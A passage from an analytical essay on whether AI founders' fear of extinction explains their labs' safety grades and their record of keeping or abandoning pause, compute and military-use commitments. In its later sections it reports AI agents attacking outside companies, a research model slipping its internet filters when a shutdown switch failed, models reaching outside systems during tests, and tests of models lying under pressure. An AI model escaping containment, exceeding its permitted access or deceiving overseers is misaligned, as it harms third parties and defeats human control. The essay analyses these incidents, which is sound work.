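Together, these figures make luck an unlikely explanation for the top three places. They can't show that the founders' beliefs are the reason, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have other things in common.

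### Other explanations for the ranking

In 2026, all five companies that answered the institute's survey ranked above all four that did not. A random ranking would produce this result 1 time in 126, so answering the survey predicts the ranking better than the founders' beliefs do. The same thing happened in 2025, when xAI answered and Meta did not. By summer 2026, Meta had started answering, xAI had stopped, and Meta had overtaken xAI.

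Answering the survey can raise a score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and lets reviewers give credit for practices that a company hasn't published, such as Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy. But a company that cares about safety may be more willing to answer questions about it, so whether a company answers may partly measure the same thing as its grade. Among the five companies that answered in 2026, the three with worried founders took the top three places, which would happen by chance 1 time in 10. Among the four that didn't answer, xAI came second, behind Alibaba. Some link between belief and score therefore remains, but these groups are tiny.

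Country could also explain the scores. The five American-owned companies rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and only 4 of the 126 possible arrangements would place them at least this high. By this measure, American ownership predicts the scores slightly better than belief does. Since every graded lab with a worried founder is American-owned, the two explanations are very hard to separate.

Law may account for some of the difference between countries. California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, whereas China has no binding national rules on the most extreme risks. Chinese companies must label AI-generated content and report some incidents. They also have less reason to publish voluntary policies when they expect the government to tell them what to do. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to make the grading fairer. Yet Mistral came last despite being subject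 to the European Union's AI Act, so strict law evidently does not guarantee a high score.

Money doesn't explain the ranking well either. Safety teams and outside testing are expensive, and Mistral is much smaller than the leading American labs. But Meta and Alibaba are both very rich and scored far below Anthropic, while xAI had a wealthy founder and came seventh.

Being ahead in the market is a better explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the highest safety scores and also make some of the most capable models. A company whose model can find unknown flaws in software has more reason to test for dangerous abilities than one whose model can't, and governments and journalists watch it more closely. A lab that is behind may also expect to copy the leaders' safety work later, as Chorzempa suggested of the Chinese labs. But the three leading labs may be ahead partly because their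 founders took AGI seriously so early. If so, the founders' beliefs affected the labs' behaviour partly by helping them get ahead, and a comparison of equally advanced labs would hide some of that effect.

### Whether the graders reward the belief itself

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to worry about existential risk, and so do several of its reviewers. One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 public statement on extinction risk, which Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg signed. According to the institute, he called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute also has links to some of the labs' backers. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded it, and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015.

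Some of the indicators come close to measuring belief directly. For one indicator, reviewers assess whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and how often they talk about them. Another records whether anyone at the company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

These indicators are too small a part of the index to produce the ranking alone. Information sharing has ten indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall score, so each would count for about a sixtieth of that score if reviewers weighted them equally. Moving from an F to an A on leaders' warnings would then add 4/60, or about 0.07 points, compared with Google DeepMind's 0.69-point lead over Meta.

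A stricter check removes both information sharing and existential safety, the two domains most closely related to belief in existential risk. Converting the published letter grades in the other four domains back into numbers gives 2.7 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.3 for Meta and 0.4 for xAI. The four labs with worried founders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) still rank first, second, third and seventh.

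The reviewers weren't lenient towards labs with worried founders. No lab scored higher than a D+ for existential safety, and several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it. If the reviewers had mainly been rewarding warnings, xAI should have scored much better, because few chief executives have warned about AI for as long as Musk has.

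The reviewers knew which company they were grading, so someone who already thought of Anthropic as the careful lab might have given it the benefit of the doubt in every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Counts of published research depend less on a reviewer's impression. The institute used a list of technical safety papers that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch had started, and extended it to May 2026. Since 2023, Anthropic had published 46 such papers, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28, compared with 9 from Meta and 4 from Alibaba. The other four companies, including xAI, had published none. These differences are large, and the papers take skilled people's time to produce. However, the list covers only research that might help avert large-scale risks, which worried founders would be expected to favour.

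### Harms that have nothing to do with extinction

A founder's fear of extinction is least likely to influence the grades for current harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide or leak private data. In this category, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. The worried group still tends to score better, but the pattern is weaker than in the overall scores. If tied companies share a place, 17 of the 126 possible groups of the same size (13.5%) would rank at least as well as the worried group.

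The labs at the top have also been linked to serious incidents. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they say chatbots encouraged. Newspaper reports have suggested that the American military may have used Claude in targeting a strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Incidents are a poor basis for ranking companies, though, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more tragedies than one with few users.

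Standardised tests of the models avoid that problem. The institute's evidence included four sets of tests by outside researchers, with results for every company except Meta.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
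| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety covers violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms, and includes attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. AIR-Bench uses 5,694 prompts to measure how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. The Center for AI Safety's tests include checks of whether a model lies under pressure and whether it refuses dangerous questions about viruses.

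On these tests the groups are much closer together. Alibaba's model did best on HELM Safety and Z.ai's on AIR-Bench. The labs with worried founders have the better average on all four, but Mistral's poor results account for much of the difference. Without Mistral, the comparison labs are slightly ahead on AIR-Bench, by 0.86 to 0.83, and almost level on TrustLLM. Google DeepMind's HELM Safety average appears to leave out a bias test on which its model scored zero. With that test included, the average would fall from 0.87 to 0.70.

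The labs with worried founders keep a clear lead only on the Center for AI Safety's tests, where they average 45 against 57 (lower is better) even with Mistral excluded. The Center organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so it may have chosen tests that matter most to people who share that worry. But some of what it tests, such as whether a model refuses to help with a dangerous virus, is worthwhile whatever one thinks about extinction.

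Founders' beliefs therefore seem to make more difference to how a company tests, studies and governs its AI than to how its chatbot answers an ordinary harmful request. This makes sense because every company that sells a chatbot wants to avoid embarrassing answers, and Chinese regulators require models to refuse certain requests. But few customers or regulators have demanded research on how to control AI more capable than people.

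### Grades for written safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides a second measure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted subjects: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are too great, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. A company would score 100% if it met every criterion to the highest possible standard.

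The companies scored between 8% and 34%. A company that matched the best existing performance on each criterion would have scored only 54%.

| Place | Company | Score | Worried founder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 34% | Yes |
| 2 | OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
| 3 | G42 | 24% | None known |
| 4 | Meta | 21% | No |
| 5 | Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes |
| 6= | Microsoft, Amazon | 18% | None known |
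| 8= | xAI | 16% | Yes |
| 8= | Nvidia | 16% | None known |
| 10 | Magic | 11% | None known |
| 11 | Naver | 10% | None known |
| 12 | Cohere | 8% | No record |

The four labs with worried founders average about 26% and the other eight about 16%. The four would place this high by chance in 31 of 495 arrangements, or 6.3%, which is close to the result for the AI Safety Index. The 6.3% figure depends on none of the other eight companies having had a worried founder, which is less certain for a small firm such as Magic than for Meta.

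The details fit the belief explanation less well. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind because it described more concretely how disasters might happen and made firmer promises to monitor its models after release. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

Grading only published frameworks also leaves out the companies that have none. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, all four with worried founders have published a framework, but only one of the other five, Meta, has. If founders' beliefs made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the five publishers would be 5 in 126, or 4%. Outside the index, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia published frameworks after they and other companies promised to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Z.ai and Mistral made the same promise but had not kept it by June 2026. A company can publish a framework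 without worried founders, although having them may make it more likely.

Agreement between the two rankings is weaker confirmation than it seems. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own domain on safety frameworks, though its reviewers chose the grades. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies wrote, so a lab could score well on promises it didn't keep, or badly because it never described its careful work. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they graded with one that has a weaker pause commitment.

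### xAI, the main counterexample

Musk had been warning about AI for nine years when he started xAI in 2023, and in 2026 he told a jury that AI "could kill us all". Two of his co-founders signed the statement on extinction risk. If a founder's belief were enough to make a lab careful, xAI should be near the top of both rankings.

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Reviewers saw "gaping holes" in the company's testing, including no results on whether its models could automate AI research. Its programme for rewarding outsiders who find security flaws excludes problems with how the models behave. In its safety framework, xAI promises to shut a system down fully if necessary, but doesn't specify who would make that decision or how a dangerous test result would affect a release.

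In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, xAI scored 31% for analysing how its models might cause harm, second only to Meta, but 5% for its plans to reduce the danger, the lowest of all twelve companies. One might expect this pattern if a founder thinks about catastrophe but hasn't built an organisation to prevent it.

xAI's conduct was also worse than its written policy. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report safety tests, although it had committed to sharing such results. A draft of its framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and the final framework, published a month later, no longer contained them.

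In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated that it produced about 3 million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. xAI first blamed its users. It then announced technical restrictions, but reporters found that the separate Grok app still made such images.

These failures don't fully explain xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. It already had an F for current harms in 2025, and its score fell most in governance and information sharing, where some decline is expected when a company stops answering the survey. The institute also added two indicators in 2026, on major incidents and military use. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's 0.52, so part of the drop may reflect changes in the index rather than in the companies.

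Some evidence favours xAI. Musk supported California's Senate Bill 1047, unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which Meta refused to sign. xAI's model also came third of eight on the Center for AI Safety's tests. The model looks better in these tests than the company does as an organisation.

xAI's record may partly reflect Musk's own idea of what makes AI safe. When he launched the company, he argued that a "maximally curious" AI would want humanity to survive because people are interesting. He also thought that training models to avoid offensive answers taught them to lie. A founder with those views could sincerely fear AI and still see little value in ordinary safety work. But they don't excuse the missing model card, because xAI could have published test results without making its model less curious.

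Another explanation is that xAI started years behind its rivals, which gives a team more reason to take risks in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But Anthropic also started late, and it now has the highest score. Its founding team included colleagues who had already worked on safety together at OpenAI, while most of xAI's co-founders had left by March 2026. This supports the idea that a founder's belief affects a lab mainly through the people it hires and keeps.

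Meta's record is almost the reverse. It was the only company whose score rose between the two editions, from 1.10 to 1.32, despite Zuckerberg's long history of playing down the danger. Some of the gain probably came from answering the survey. But Meta also expanded its framework to cover loss of control, and reviewers noticed a change in attitude after new leaders took over its AI work in 2025. Before joining Meta, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, co-wrote a paper that warned of rogue actors using superintelligence to make biological weapons. LeCun left in November 2025. If Wang's arrival made Meta more careful, the views of a lab's current leaders may matter more than those of its founders. However, Musk still runs xAI, which he founded, and it has not earned a better grade.

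## Whether the commitments held under pressure

A company can publish a good safety framework and abandon it once it hurts its business. A founder's belief in existential risk should therefore show most clearly in what the lab gives up, for example by delaying a model while rivals catch up. Since 2023 the leading labs have loosened most of the promises that might have stopped their work. Some have also accepted serious losses, though fear of extinction explains only part of them.

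### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Level 3, for instance, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than it could add the necessary safeguards.

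Anthropic kept the commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024, but added an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. It separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its duty when a very capable model lacks adequate safeguards now depends on its rivals.

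| Situation | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead is significant |
| Every rival at that level has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, though from October 2024 Anthropic might lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

The bottom row probably describes the present. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). For the middle row to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence about every close rival's safeguards.

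The new rules on delay cover only models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. That point may be near. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, although METR's measure may differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments relating to competitors.

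Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. It also said that the political mood in Washington had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

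Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to pause. It wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it withdrew the commitment just when keeping it was likely to become burdensome. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The old policy had also pushed Anthropic to build the Level 3 filters, which it switched on in May 2025.

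The change damaged trust partly because Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that it tied them "to a mast", as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

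Competition explains this change better than a loss of fear does, since Amodei still warned of catastrophe after February 2026. A worried founder could sincerely think the world is in more danger if careful labs fall behind, but a founder who cared only about market share would have made the same change.

### Similar changes at other labs

The other large American labs with pause commitments weakened them too.

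| Lab | Original promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: not to release a model whose risk stayed "high" after safeguards, or keep developing one whose risk stayed "critical" | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: to hold back release or development, or take extra precautions, if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready | February 2025: may make its own safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt them |
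| Meta | February 2025: to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce | By mid-2026: weakened or removed, according to outside reviewers |

The reviewers who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute described the changes at all four as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

OpenAI and Google gave much the same reason as Anthropic, that one company's precautions do less good if others skip them. To use its exception, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, say publicly that it is relaxing its requirements, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

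These changes complicate Amodei's account of how a careful lab improves its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. When someone turns down other offers to join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the other companies why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Rivals did copy Anthropic's framework after 2023. But the idea of an exception for careless rivals also appeared first at Anthropic, in the 2024 footnote, and then at Google and OpenAI. Those labs may have copied the weaker promise as readily as the stronger one, or each lab may have reached it independently under the same pressure.

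### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to "superalignment", its term for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

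Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more GPUs. People who had worked on or with the team later told the New Yorker that it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, that fifth would be only 2% of the new total. The low percentage is therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise than the rejected requests are.

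Commercial pressure is the most likely explanation for the shortfall, because ChatGPT's customers and the teams building new models needed the same chips as the superalignment team. OpenAI does not appear to have given a public explanation. It could not easily blame competition from less careful rivals, because the promise did not require it to delay a model. The superalignment pledge is therefore stronger evidence against OpenAI than its weaker pause commitment.

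### Military work and the Pentagon's demand

Several labs also dropped their bans on military work. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, saying it wanted to allow national security projects such as cybersecurity. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Meta opened its models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance three months later. Anthropic, which never made a founding promise to avoid all military work, made exceptions to its rules for some government agencies and began offering Claude to them through Palantir in 2024.

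These changes are weak evidence about whether founders fear extinction. A founder can worry about losing control of AI and still want democracies to have the strongest armies, as Amodei does. Labs with and without worried founders moved in the same direction, which would be expected if large contracts and rivalry with China drove the changes.

Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of whether a lab will accept a loss. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that new AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic, which also had a contract worth up to $200 million, insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to agree.

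After Amodei refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic's business with every company that sells to the American military. Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed. In October it still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its investors.

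Principles other than fear of extinction best explain this refusal. Amodei argued that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that today's models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. The second argument is close to a worry about losing control of AI, but neither argument depends on a risk to all humanity. The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefit. Its chatbot app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within days, though the company could not have counted on that when it refused.

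Other founders who worried about existential risk chose differently. Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline and said it had preserved similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

Anthropic defied the government in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. Refusing a customer costs money but lets researchers keep improving the model, whereas a pause gives rivals time to overtake it. Anthropic seems more willing to lose revenue than its place at the frontier, as one would expect from its founding strategy.

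### Training pauses and delays

OpenAI has paused training twice, each time after its models escaped their restrictions. In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its agents had attacked outside companies, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and moved resources to safety work (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI said it wanted to ensure the technology was safe (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

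OpenAI's second pause followed a separate escape on 20 September. An internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off most of the internet, and its shutdown switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days. The incidents are enough to explain them without any fear of extinction. Belief in existential risk may have made the pauses longer or broader, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares beyond 2026, telling Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay could be costly, but companies may have many reasons to postpone a share sale.

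Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of belief. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

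No law required the delay, which Anthropic announced less than two weeks after becoming a listed company. Its investors might reasonably have preferred the model sooner. But better security also protects a valuable product, and nobody outside the company can verify that the model would otherwise have been ready for training in November.

Incidents also had some influence at Anthropic. Since July it had disclosed cases of its models reaching outside systems during security tests. Herbst reports that in October the company cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Amodei had also urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

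### Laws and political money

Founders who fear extinction have reason to support binding rules, even expensive ones, but such founders split over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed more clearly over later bills.

In 2025 California passed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by joining federal or European arrangements instead, and Meta began funding political groups to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation. Anthropic gave up fairly little by endorsing the bill, because it already published most of what the bill required.

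A bill in Illinois was a harder test. It would have protected AI developers from liability for some disasters, including ones that killed at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic would have received the same protection, so it was arguing against its own legal interest.

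The companies' political money also went to opposing sides. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group wants one national set of rules instead of separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

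Brockman gave the money in his own name, so the money is not direct evidence of OpenAI's policy. He may also think that national rules would reduce the danger more than state laws could. But OpenAI and Anthropic both count as labs with worried founders, and no one could have predicted from that alone which side their leaders would fund. According to Lotz, Amodei now argues that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrays political institutions as very slow.

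### Staff who shared the fear

Employees who believe in the danger are well placed to notice when a lab stops acting on it. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman in August. That month, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

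Sutskever and Schulman had both been at OpenAI from the beginning, so their departures fit the Stanford finding that long-serving employees are the most likely to leave when a company changes its organizational model.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 shows that a lab founded by people worried about existential risk can also be criticised for weak safety work. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems, and he left the industry.

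Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. This is direct testimony for the view that founders' fear speeds up the race, but it comes from one researcher, who may not have taken part in the company's strategic decisions.

Hubinger, the head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, so people who share a strong fear of extinction can still disagree about whether to work at a frontier lab.

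The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee. Axios quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it".

Many employees want the government to help make slowing down possible. Their July statement asking for this, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures, and Sutskever added a comment in support. Signing was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but it put pressure on the signatories' own employers as well as on Washington.

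### Amodei's offer to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

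Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he proposed slower progress rather than a halt, and he offered to take only the first of his three steps unilaterally.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's | Each company, with Anthropic committing at once |
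| Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Rival companies together, with government help |
| Democratic and authoritarian governments agree on limits | Governments, including China's |

The first step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not cause one. The second is legally difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei also said that any slowdown among democracies should not exceed the lead that American companies have over Chinese ones.

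Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the proposal within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls to slow down. Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access and could work on safety without waiting for a new law or an exemption from competition rules, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

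Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had beaten OpenAI commercially and made a profit for two quarters in a row, and it was preparing to sell shares.

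Anthropic's offer to join a collective slowdown is harder to interpret because Anthropic is ahead. A leader keeps its lead if all the labs slow down together but gives it up by slowing down alone, so a purely self-interested leader would also ask for a joint slowdown and avoid a unilateral one. Only what Anthropic has done without its rivals can help distinguish fear of existential risk from self-interest. Mainly, it has let in evaluators and delayed its own work.

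In November Amodei added a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if people lost control of AI after six more generations of models, the 14-day waits would delay that loss of control by at most 84 days. By the same reasoning, the waits Amodei wants in law would delay it by about 12 to 18 months. The 84 days is a generous estimate, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models during each wait.

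Häggström wants the labs to stop at once and warn the public, which supporters call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei replies that stopping AI is neither possible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build it first and people would lose its benefits. He also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders can't test this promise, because he has not said what evidence would change his mind.

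### Whether stopping alone would hand over the lead

The labs' defence holds only if the companies that overtake a paused lab are less careful than it is. Anthropic can say this of every rival, since it ranks first in the AI Safety Index, but its closest competitors are OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which rank second and third. A short pause would probably put one of them in front, while a much less careful lab such as xAI or DeepSeek would need more time to catch up. OpenAI's case is weaker still, because stopping might give the lead to Anthropic, which the reviewers judged more careful.

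The argument against pausing is stronger for a long pause than a short one. During a long pause, DeepSeek and xAI might catch up, and Anthropic would have fewer advanced models to study and less influence over the law. But a lab could accept that argument and still promise to stop for a few months when its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's old commitment was to pause only until it had the safeguards it required.

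Meta's conduct is another problem for the defence. Zuckerberg did not share the founders' fear of extinction, and Meta had no lead to protect from less careful rivals. Yet it weakened its pause commitment, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Ordinary competition is therefore enough to produce this kind of retreat, and founders' worries about careless rivals may add little to the explanation.

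Meta's retreat also partly supports the defence, because it shows that a lab that kept its promise could not have relied on its rivals to keep theirs. Outside evaluators could make that defence harder to use. If the leading labs all gave evaluators the access that Amodei and Altman have promised, Anthropic would have much better evidence about its rivals' safeguards. Where those safeguards were strong, Anthropic's policy would require it to match them or delay.
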